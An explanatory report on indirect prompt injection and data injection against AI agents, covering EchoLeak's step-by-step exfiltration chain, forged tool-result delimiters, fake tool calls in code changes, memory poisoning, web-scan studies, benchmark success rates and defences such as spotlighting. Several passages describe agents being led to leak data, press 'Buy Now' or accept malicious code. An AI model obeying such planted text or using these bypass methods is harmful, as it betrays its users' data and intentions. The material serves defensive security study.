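### False data without a foreign command

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied attacks of this second sort. They divide what an agent receives into instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U. The sender's address that the mail server attaches to an email belongs to T, and the body of the email, which anyone can write, belongs to U. An attacker adds some text m to the body. If the model takes m for an instruction, it behaves roughly as if m had been in I all along:

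LLM(I, T, U + m) ≈ LLM(I + m, T, U)

That is ordinary cross-prompt injection, and it is also what a low separation score would lead one to expect. In data injection the model takes m for trusted data:

LLM(I, T, U + m) ≈ LLM(I, T + m, U)

For example, Priya asks her assistant to find the most recent bank details from a supplier and send them to the accounts department. A stranger has sent her an email whose body imitates the layout of the mail tool's results. The model mistakes this one email for two, the second from the supplier with a new account number. The assistant then does what Priya asked and sends the attacker's account number to the accounts department. Priya would not have been fooled in her own mail program, because it would have shown her a single message from a stranger.

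The trick relies on delimiters, the characters that show where one piece of data ends and the next begins. When a mail tool puts a stranger's text into a structured result, it alters any delimiters in the text so that ordinary programs, which follow strict rules for reading them, won't mistake them for real ones. Language models process text less strictly, and Choi and colleagues found that they often treated the altered characters as real delimiters. Even with a wrong character, such as a dollar sign in place of a quotation mark, the trick worked on GPT-5.2 in 38.8% of attacks on data in JSON, a common format for tool results.

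Researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 157 cases, including emails, calendar entries and code comments. The models returned the attacker's data in 31.3% to 43.3% of the attacks on JSON, and in 33.3% to 100% of those on web pages. The researchers then ran 108 data attacks and 935 instruction attacks against an agent built on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks such as handling mail and banking. The data attacks succeeded in 49.1% of cases and the instruction attacks in 0.2%.

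This result does not show that injected instructions have stopped working. The 935 instruction attacks came with the benchmark, while the researchers designed the data attacks themselves and aimed them at a weakness that developers had paid little attention to. Choi and colleagues attribute the 0.2% to training against injected instructions, so a fair comparison would need new instruction attacks that take this training into account. The experiment does show that an agent can resist the familiar instruction attacks nearly perfectly and still be easy to mislead. A filter that flagged about a third of the instruction attacks caught none of the 108 data attacks, which contain no suspicious commands.

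The attack also worked on real products. Several browser agents number the buttons on a web page and give the model a list of which number goes with which button. The researchers wrote a product review that imitated an entry in this list and reused the number of the "Buy Now" button. An agent trying to open more reviews would then press "Buy Now" instead. Claude in Chrome, one of the affected agents, asked the user for permission to click but didn't say what it would click on. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack because it gave buttons random labels that an outsider couldn't predict.

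With programming agents, the researchers went further and forged the record of the agent's own work. They gave a proposed code change a description containing a fake tool call to fetch the new code, followed by harmless code as the result. The agent reviewed the harmless code, judged the change safe and tried to accept the real code, which was malicious and which it had never fetched. The software asked the user to confirm, but the explanation it displayed was based on the same forged tool call.

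### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem, which for years was one of the most damaging flaws on the web. Most applications query their databases in SQL. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, pasting the visitor's input into the middle of an SQL command. A visitor who types the right delimiter can end the name early and add another command, which the database then runs.

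The remedy is the parameterised query. The programmer gives the database a command with a placeholder for the customer's name, then supplies the name separately. Whatever the name contains, the database treats it as a name to look for and never as part of the command. This works even against new kinds of attack text, because the programmer doesn't have to recognise malicious names.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025, he explains that a database handles commands and values differently, so its designers could build a barrier between them. A language model uses all of its input in the same way, to predict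 the next token. Developers can mark the data or train the model to give it less weight, but in his view the model still has no inherent distinction between data and instructions. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to plan for the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to its tools. For Priya's assistant, that would mean a stranger searching the company's files and sending mail in her name.

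Zverev and colleagues make the same diagnosis but are more hopeful. They cite SQL injection, and the processor feature that stops a computer from running data as code, as cases in which engineers eventually separated instructions from data. *ASIDE* proposes a design that attempts this by giving data a different internal representation from instructions. David C's argument is strongest when applied to models as they are built today. It doesn't rule out building one differently, though he never claims to be certain about that.

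A harder problem is that Priya wants the email to affect what her assistant does. If the supplier moves the delivery to Friday, the assistant should say Friday. A database can store a customer's name without the name changing what the command does, but an agent often has to choose its next action based on what it has just read. A parameterised query also doesn't check whether a value is true, so it will store a fraudster's account number as the supplier's bank details. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly could make the same mistake.

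## What has happened in deployed systems?

The theft of Priya's price list is invented, but security researchers have carried out much the same attack on a real office assistant. They have found related flaws in several other products, and Microsoft's testers regularly compromise agents with injected text. The public web also contains thousands of planted instructions, many of them pranks, advertising or attempts to keep AI crawlers away. There is much less evidence of actual victims.

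### EchoLeak

The office assistant was Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the researchers named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and Teams chats and adding what it finds to the model's context. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email. Aim Labs, the research arm of the company Aim Security, built an attack on this basis. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how it worked:

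1. The attacker emails an employee. The email's instructions read as if they were meant for the employee and never mention AI. Microsoft's XPIA classifier, a filter trained to recognise injected instructions, lets them through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot's search picks up the email. To make this more likely, the attacker has written a long email with sections on common topics, such as leave or the training of new staff, and repeated the instructions in each.
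3. The instructions make the model take the most sensitive information in its context and add it to a web address on the attacker's server.
4. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter misses a less common way of writing them. The attacker uses this to turn the address into an image, which the browser tries to fetch without a click.
5. The browser accepts images only from a list of approved sites. One of these is a Microsoft Teams service that fetches content from other sites on request. The browser contacts Teams, Teams contacts the attacker's server, and the data arrives there.

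The email also told its reader never to refer to it, so Copilot didn't list it as a source.

Ravia calls this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. He still has to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email, but this can happen in ordinary use. The attacker could get anything then in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched. The context holds less than everything the employee can open, but the email stays in the mailbox, and a later question could bring it up again alongside more valuable information.

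Several defences had to fail for this to work, and some of them had little to do with AI. The link filter missed a valid way of writing a link, and the list of approved sites included one that would forward requests to anyone. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends a stricter list, along with access rules based on where text came from. Ravia similarly argues that an email from outside the company shouldn't be able to make the model draw on the company's internal data, however it is worded.

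Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Ravia thinks no setting available to customers would have stopped the attack. If so, their safety depended for about four months on nobody else finding the flaw. Microsoft, which runs the service and is best placed to check, said that no customers were affected, but outsiders can't verify this. Ravia's account is good evidence that the attack chain worked, but he doesn't give a success rate, and his company sells protection against such attacks.

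Copilot has had at least one other serious flaw since then. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) covers CVE-2026-42824, a critical command injection flaw that could let an outsider obtain information. Microsoft had fixed the flaw when it published the entry in June, and lists it as not exploited. Microsoft doesn't explain in the entry, which is only a few lines long, whether the commands went through the model.

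### Coding agents, browser agents and memory

Coding agents are attractive targets because they can often run commands on a developer's computer, where passwords and access keys tend to be stored. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes an August 2025 demonstration by the security company Zenity using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Jira, a program companies use to track bugs and tasks. A harmless-looking Jira ticket could run code in Cursor without any action by the developer and extract credentials from local files. If a company lets its customers file tickets, an attacker could try this without an account there.

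*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents in about ten days in July 2026. One team, at Manifold Security, examined Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, which has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. The agent didn't check whether a person had made the click, so another browser extension could forge one in six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google Doc.

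The Hacker News (2026) explains that the other extension must already be able to run a script on Claude's website. In the default mode, Claude still asks the user to approve the task. Users who had switched on "Act without asking" wouldn't see the approval request, and Manifold raises its rating from high to critical for them.

Anthropic had tried to fix an earlier version of this flaw, called ClaudeBleed. LayerX, another security company, had found that the extension trusted any script running on Claude's website, including scripts injected by other extensions. Such a script could send Claude any prompt and bypass the confirmation step. In May, Anthropic restricted outside callers to a fixed set of tasks. The Hacker News reports that, according to Manifold, forged clicks could still trigger those tasks eight versions later, in the release current in July.

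In both flaws, the command comes from rogue software in the user's browser and not from something Claude has read, so neither is really a cross-prompt injection. They belong with the older flaws, such as the OpenClaw page that sent its token to any address it was given. But the result for the user is similar to that of an injection, since the agent reads private mail on someone else's behalf. A company that worried only about hidden text in emails would miss these flaws.

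Zenity's other attack, which it called AgentForger, began with an email offering a time-saving AI tool. A link in the email opened ChatGPT with a prompt already filled in. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, one click was enough to build and publish a new agent in the victim's account. This agent could use services the victim had already connected, such as Outlook or Google Drive, so no new consent screen appeared. The prompt also changed the agent's settings so that it would never ask before reading, writing or deleting anything. The agent then took new instructions from the attacker every five minutes.

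According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider*, the problem was reported to OpenAI on 4 June 2026. OpenAI fixed it within four days by removing the part of the link that could carry a prompt, and Zenity published afterwards. The fix was far quicker than the one for EchoLeak, perhaps because OpenAI had only one feature to remove.

Attackers can also plant instructions in an assistant's memory. In Radware's *ZombieAgent* demonstration, a user shared a file with ChatGPT, and ChatGPT saved instructions hidden in the file to its memory. From then on, it carried out the attacker's task, leaking private data, before it answered any question. Microsoft had shown a similar attack on its own GPT-4o email assistant, but Radware attacked a very widely used product.

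These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible in real products and that the flaws keep coming back in new forms. They can't show how common such flaws are, because security companies publish the attacks that worked, usually sell a product that would have helped stop them, and have no reason to write about the products they failed to break.

### A year of attacks by Microsoft's red team

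Attacks like EchoLeak also work on other products. Microsoft's AI Red Team spent a year attacking deployed agents and reported in June 2026 that injection was its most reliable way in, often combined with memory poisoning. In several tests, Microsoft reports, an outside input led to a serious result, such as data theft or access to other systems in the network, without any human action after the agent was started.

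The testers also succeeded with slower attacks. They might add information early in a session that biased the agent's later decisions, or lead it through a series of small steps that each looked harmless. No single input or action was clearly suspicious, so a defender could notice the attack only by examining the whole session, which most of the systems had no way to do.

Microsoft published no success rates, so "most reliable" means only that injection worked more often than the other methods of attack, whether that was nine times in ten or three. The findings still deserve more weight than another demonstration by an outside firm, because Microsoft sells agents and has little reason to exaggerate how easily they can be broken.

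### Injected text on the open web

Google searched the public web for planted instructions to find out whether anyone outside the security profession is attempting prompt injection, which demonstrations and tests can't show. It published the results in April 2026. The search used Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages every month but leaves out most social media. Google first looked for well-known phrases from injection attacks, then had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and finally had people review the results. The later steps were needed because most of the phrase matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

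Many of the real instructions were harmless. Some site owners told visiting AI systems to change their tone as a joke, and others asked them to include useful context when summarizing the page. Businesses tried to get AI assistants to recommend them over their competitors. Other owners wanted to keep AI systems out, and one tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to make an agent delete all the files on the user's computer. These attempts were crude, and most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

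The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the counts behind this figure. A rise from 25 pages to 33 would also be 32%, and a few site owners could cause a change that small. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more and attackers can use AI to cut their costs. That seems likely to me too on general grounds, but the 32% figure adds little evidence for it.

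In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which presents examples from live websites. One contained step-by-step directions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another was meant to steer donations to a payment link. Others were meant to obtain secret keys or make a coding assistant delete what looks like a backup folder. Site owners had hidden most of them from human visitors, for instance in tiny transparent letters or in parts of the page's code that browsers don't display.

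Sewani sees signs of organised tooling because similar wording turned up on several sites, but the examples support this only weakly. One is a request for a poem about corn, another is an instruction to scatter the word "cows" through the summary, and a third is labelled "AI funnies". People copy jokes from each other without any organisation. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two reports and concludes that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint's ten cases came from a search for suspicious pages, so they can't show how common such pages are.

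The best figures on prompt injections on the web come from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026). *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 telltale phrases. The search found 27,860 matches. Removing tutorials, news articles and similar content left 12,075 instructions, on 9,676 pages but only 285 hosts. Results from two other search services, which scan internet-facing machines directly, raised the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

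In Khodayari and colleagues' Common Crawl figures, about one page in 124,000 contains a planted instruction, so their description of the problem as widespread seems too strong. An agent that opened a thousand random pages a day would find one roughly every four months, and it would usually be silly. The most common pattern in the full collection is an instruction for the model to return random numbers.

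They also sorted the Common Crawl cases by who had put the text there:

| Who added the text | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors of content, such as job advertisements | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, for example in comments | 220 | 127 | 81 |

The last row matters most for anyone who relies on visiting only reputable sites to stay safe, because it covers instructions that strangers added to pages they don't own. But it has by far the fewest instructions and pages. More than half of the operators' instructions were in HTTP headers, which are information a server sends along with a page. An assistant that receives only the page's text would not see those instructions.

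Across the full collection, about 4,000 instructions were meant to protect a site's content, about 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and roughly 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. Many site owners evidently use injection to keep AI systems away from their content, but it doesn't work very well. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, smaller models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These figures apply to the crude instructions that people actually post, and a skilled attacker would write better ones.

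### Companies that plant recommendations

Some businesses use "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to influence AI assistants, a more promising method than hiding text on a page. Microsoft described these buttons in February 2026. Clicking one opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations.

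Microsoft found 50 such prompts in links from 60 days of email traffic. They came from 31 legitimate businesses in 14 industries, including health and finance, and one of the businesses sold security products. Promoters of free software for adding these buttons advertise it as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

This is the clearest evidence that people outside security research use memory poisoning for profit. Unlike in the attack on Priya's assistant, the user clicks a button and the text arrives as her own request, but she is no more aware of what she is asking for. Microsoft doesn't report how many assistants stored a recommendation or how many purchases changed as a result. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviour reported earlier.

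### Attacks with victims

The clearest cases of harm in AI deployments so far involved kinds of flaw older than prompt injection. The malicious LiteLLM release ran on other people's machines, and Anthropic's misconfigured tests reached three real organisations, but neither required an injected instruction. Microsoft's red team also cites 336 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace, including some that posed as trading bots and stole credentials. These plugins show that attackers are interested in agents, but a plugin can steal passwords without fooling a model.

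The public evidence on injection itself is mostly indirect. Google and Forcepoint found planted text but reported no losses from it. Microsoft's incident response team has said that attackers used poisoned tool descriptions against company agents in 2026, which is closer to direct evidence, but it named no victim. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools to target AI agents. If so, the amateurish text that Google found in February may already be a poor guide to what attackers can do, though the development of such tools doesn't show that anyone has used them to steal anything.

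The public record probably misses some attacks. Priya would probably not notice the theft of her price list. Her company might discover the leak months later and blame a stolen password or a disloyal employee, especially if it had kept no record of what the assistant had read. Even a company that worked out what had happened might keep quiet.

The web scans would also miss such an attack, because all three searched public pages for familiar phrases. EchoLeak's email did not mention AI and would have been in a private mailbox. An attacker who wants one company's price list has little reason to publish instructions on a public website.

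The web counts can also overstate the threat. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, one instruction that sends users to a different site appears 1,262 times, all on a single host. Counting pages instead of site owners treats one person's decision as hundreds of attacks, and counting pranks as attacks inflates the figure further.

These errors affect different kinds of attack, so they don't cancel out. The scans probably exaggerate how many people are seriously attacking agents through public web pages, while thefts through email and shared documents could go almost entirely uncounted. Companies that run large assistants could do the most to settle the matter by publishing how many injected emails their filters catch and how many they later discover got through.

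## How often do these attacks succeed against current models?

Companies that run AI assistants rarely publish how often their assistants follow instructions injected into emails, so the best estimates come from tests in which researchers stage the attack. In the tests Anthropic published in July 2026, a single attempt against its Claude Opus 5 model succeeded at most about 4% of the time, and usually far less. Success rates were higher when attackers could keep trying, and much higher against some other current models.

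### The parts of a test

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built the test bed that many later studies use. One of its simulated workplaces has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, all filled with invented data. Each test case combines four things:

1. A user task, such as asking the agent how many appointments the user has today.
2. An attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to send the user's Facebook security code to the attacker.
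3. A planted text that tells the agent to pursue this goal. It sits somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, and where the agent will look while doing the user's task.
4. A check on the final state. Ordinary code compares the workplace before and after the run, for example to see whether the agent sent the code to the attacker's address.

Some other benchmarks use a language model to judge the outcome. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because a successful injection might also fool the judge.

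AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace. The original version had 40 user tasks and 6 goals for office work, 21 and 5 for the messaging program Slack, 20 and 7 for travel booking, and 16 and 9 for banking, which makes 629 cases in total. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), there are now more than 900.

AgentDojo has three measures:

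- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful on the side.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker reaches his goal.

Suppose Priya's assistant is tested on 100 cases that each contain an attack. It leaks something in 8, finishes the job without leaking anything in 70, and gets confused or gives up in the other 22. Its attack success rate is 8% and its utility under attack is 70%. An assistant that refused to open any email would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so the attack success rate means little without the other two measures.

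An agent can also score well because it is incompetent. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried. Without an attack, no model at that time completed more than 66% of the user tasks, and attacks on the best agents succeeded in less than 25% of cases. Those models are long out of date. To separate safety from incompetence, AgentDojo can also test whether the agent can achieve the attacker's goal when given it as an ordinary request.

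A check on the final state misses attacks that work by persuading the user. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a seller planted text in its own product listing. An assistant built on GPT-5 then recommended the product and justified the recommendation using information about the user's needs. Compared with neutral text, the planted text raised the share of users who chose the product by 33.7 to 77.4 percentage points, depending on the simulated environment. The users were also language models, so the size of the effect on real people is unknown. The assistant used only its normal permissions and the user approved the choice, so a check for forbidden actions would not detect the attack.

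### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

AgentDojo comes with prewritten attack texts that anyone training a model can read. A very low attack success rate, such as the 0.2% that Choi and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2, may therefore mean only that the model has learned to recognise those texts.

*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from Chinese developers using an automated attack that revises the injected text after each failure. The tests used 510 AgentDojo cases and 248 cases from InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark that gives the model a single doctored tool result. The table shows the share of cases in which the attack achieved its goal.

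| Model | AgentDojo, supplied text | AgentDojo, revised text | InjecAgent, supplied text | InjecAgent, revised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 33.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 26.5% | 2.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 32.4% | 3.6% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 47.8% | 3.2% | 90.3% |

All four models appeared nearly immune to the attack texts supplied with InjecAgent. Revising those texts alone raised the attack success rate against DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 3.2% to 90.3%. The revisions helped less on AgentDojo. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, was enough to write them.

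The success of the revised attacks also varied with the kind of work. On average, they succeeded in 53.7% of banking cases but only 11.1% of office cases, which are the closest to Priya's assistant. Chen and colleagues think this is because the attacker's goals in banking look more like ordinary requests. For example, a payment to the attacker can resemble the bills the agent already pays.

They also attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and fully succeeded on 5 of 9 targets. Claude Code was running MiniMax-M2.1 rather than a Claude model, so this result is evidence about the protections in the surrounding software, but very little evidence about how well Claude resists injection.

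The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached the same conclusion about fixed tests from its early experiments on hijacking agents. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that evaluations need to be adaptive because a system that withstands known attacks may still fall to new ones. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) also proposes an adaptive method, based on a study of 14 models, that isolates one variable at a time.

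### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the published document describing the model and its safety tests, includes three adaptive injection tests. In the tests of coding and of operating a computer through its screen, Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts per scenario. The browsing test used attacks by professional red-teamers and allowed 10 attempts per scenario.

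The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The model reasoned at length before acting in all runs.

| Task | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
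| Browsing | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The safeguards are separate programs that inspect what the model reads and, in the browsing test, what it is about to do. Anthropic's browsing product always runs with some of them, so the middle column shows results for the model without safeguards, not for the product customers use.

Opus 5 is a big improvement on Opus 4.8 in every row, but two of the results may understate the risk. In the coding test, Anthropic reused attacks that Shade had refined against earlier models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. And if the 129 scenarios in the other test were a random sample, finding none broken would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% (the 95% upper bound).

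Anthropic points out that its tests favor the attacker in other ways. The test attacker knows the scenarios and gets many attempts, while a real attacker doesn't know exactly how the target is set up and risks detection with each attempt.

Newer models aren't always safer. Without safeguards, 29.7% of the browsing attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, another recent Anthropic model, compared with 5.9% against its predecessor, Mythos Preview. The earlier figure comes from VentureBeat's account of the Opus 4.8 card from May. Both cards give 31.5% for Opus 4.8, so the two tests were probably the same. Only 0.45% of coding attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, so its coding score would have been a poor basis for choosing it as a browser agent.

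### A test that compares developers

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to hijack AI agents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute helped design one of these, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, where attackers had to take over an agent without the user noticing. Gray Swan counted more than 272,000 attempts and reports that no model was immune. It sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from worrying results, but the involvement of two government institutes makes the contest more credible than a vendor's own demonstration.

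Attacks from these contests now serve as a benchmark, and both Anthropic and OpenAI report results on it. The table shows the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% | |
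| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% | |

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model in both columns, show that the columns aren't interchangeable, so we can't conclude that Opus 5 is about four times as robust as Astra. Anthropic used attacks from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 1,810 attacks from the first quarter and April. The later attacks may be stronger. OpenAI also ran Astra with its safeguards on. A fair comparison would test both models on the same attacks with the same kind of protection.

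The origin of the attacks can affect how comparable the results are, even within one column. Anthropic warns that its result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable with the others, because that model was included in the contest that supplied the attacks. Attacks written against one model tend to work better on it than on a model they weren't written for.

OpenAI's internal tests give much lower success rates and rank the GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which was easily the least robust of the three on Gray Swan's attacks.

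The internal attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. A model trained against GPT-Red may have learned to resist its particular attacks as well as gaining some general resistance. OpenAI reports that the internal attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, down from 3.77% against Sol. The success rate of Gray Swan's attacks fell proportionally less, from 27.0% to 8.5%, but that improvement is more convincing because the attacks came from an open contest.

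The evidence on Google's models is thinner. SecurityWeek reported that one adaptive attack, in an email scenario, succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, but both models are old. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks against the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. If true, this suggests Carbon is hard to attack with existing texts, but PromptArmor is a security company promoting its own benchmark, and nobody else seems to have confirmed the claim.

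### What repeated attempts do

An attacker who fails with one email can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, in ten attempts and 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, in a hundred. A defence that stops 99% of attacks would probably fail at least once against someone who sent Priya a hundred emails.

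The formula is useful as a warning, but it predicts actual success rates poorly because attempts are rarely independent. The table compares its predictions with testers' measurements. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark covered in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Anthropic's Opus 5 card.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
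|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula always gives too high a figure because the single-attempt rate is an average over situations, some of which are much easier to attack than others. If attacks work 10% of the time in one situation and never work in nine others, the average is 1%, the same as before. After a hundred attempts in each, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the first situation and failed in the rest. His success rate over the ten situations is then 10%, while the formula gives 63%.

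Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 is close to this imaginary case. Without safeguards, about 15 of Shade's 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the fourteen scenarios. If these successes had been spread at random, Shade would have broken about nine scenarios. About one attempt in thirteen worked in the scenario it did break, but in each of the others 200 attempts were no more successful than one.

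Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker less than the formula predicts. But if Priya's assistant is weak in a situation it handles every day, such as a supplier asking for a document, her risk is much higher than the average rate, and an attacker who discovers the weakness can exploit it again.

Independence can also fail in the attacker's favour. The formula assumes that p stays the same, but an attacker who learns from each failure can raise it. The attacks that Chen and colleagues revised on InjecAgent started with a success rate near zero, and repeating a text that never works, however often, would not have reached 90%.

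If an attacker sends the same email to a thousand employees and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker can expect ten successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. Independence affects only how far the actual number is likely to fall from ten. When all the employees use the same assistant, the email might fail every time, or it might work on a large part of the company at once.

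### Other reasons the figures differ

The success rate for a single model can vary greatly with the type of agent. VentureBeat compared two results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, no attacks succeeded, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. A chatbot without tools may obey injected text just as readily, but it can do less harm.

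The tests also change. Opus 4.6 withstood every coding attack in February, but its successor, Opus 4.8, let through 7.03% in the July card. The newer model may have been worse, but it seems more likely that Anthropic was using stronger attacks by then. The same may have happened with browsing. In an earlier Anthropic test, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, compared with 31.5% for the later Opus 4.8. Comparing scores from different cards can therefore understate progress or hide it.

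Testers also differ in which attacks they count. In the Opus 4.5 browsing test, Anthropic counted only attacks the model encountered. For the Opus 5 card, it picked environments in which the model would always see the attack. In ordinary use, many planted texts never reach the model, because it doesn't open the email or the search returns something else.

Some tests use only cases known to be difficult to defend. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) covers a study of small models specially trained to resist injection. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo. Attackers that rewrote their texts about 250 times succeeded in up to 10% of 40 cases, but the researchers had chosen those cases because simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected model. The difference between the two rates therefore reflects both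 better attacks and harder cases.

The same study gives a reason to distrust large attack counts. One automated tool produced 7,132 working attacks on a small model, but the researchers concluded that such tools often find one trick and reword it repeatedly. The tools check for variety, but one could pass its check by changing capital letters. A developer who reports resistance to thousands of attacks may therefore have tested only a few ideas.

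The chance that someone will steal Priya's price list depends not only on these rates but also on how many attackers try, how often her assistant reads what they send, and whether it can send the file out. Suppose her company receives 500 malicious emails a year, the assistant reads 200 of them, and 1% of those succeed. Attackers would then hijack the assistant twice a year on average, but they could get the price list only if the assistant's permissions allowed it.

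## Can models be trained or shielded to ignore injected instructions?

If 1% of the malicious emails that Priya's assistant reads succeed, developers can try to lower that rate by making the model harder to fool. They can mark untrusted text, train the model to disregard instructions in it, screen it with a separate program, or intervene in the model's internal calculations. Microsoft calls defences like these probabilistic, because they make an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out. Each of the four approaches has stopped nearly every attack in some published test, but most did much worse when attackers could adapt to the defence.

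### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting changes text from outside sources so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three modes. In each, the developer explains the change in the instructions and tells the model not to obey anything in the changed text.

- Delimiting puts a special marker before and after the text.
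- Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, so the model receives "The^delivery^is^on^Friday".
- Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which looks like gibberish to a person but which a capable model can read.

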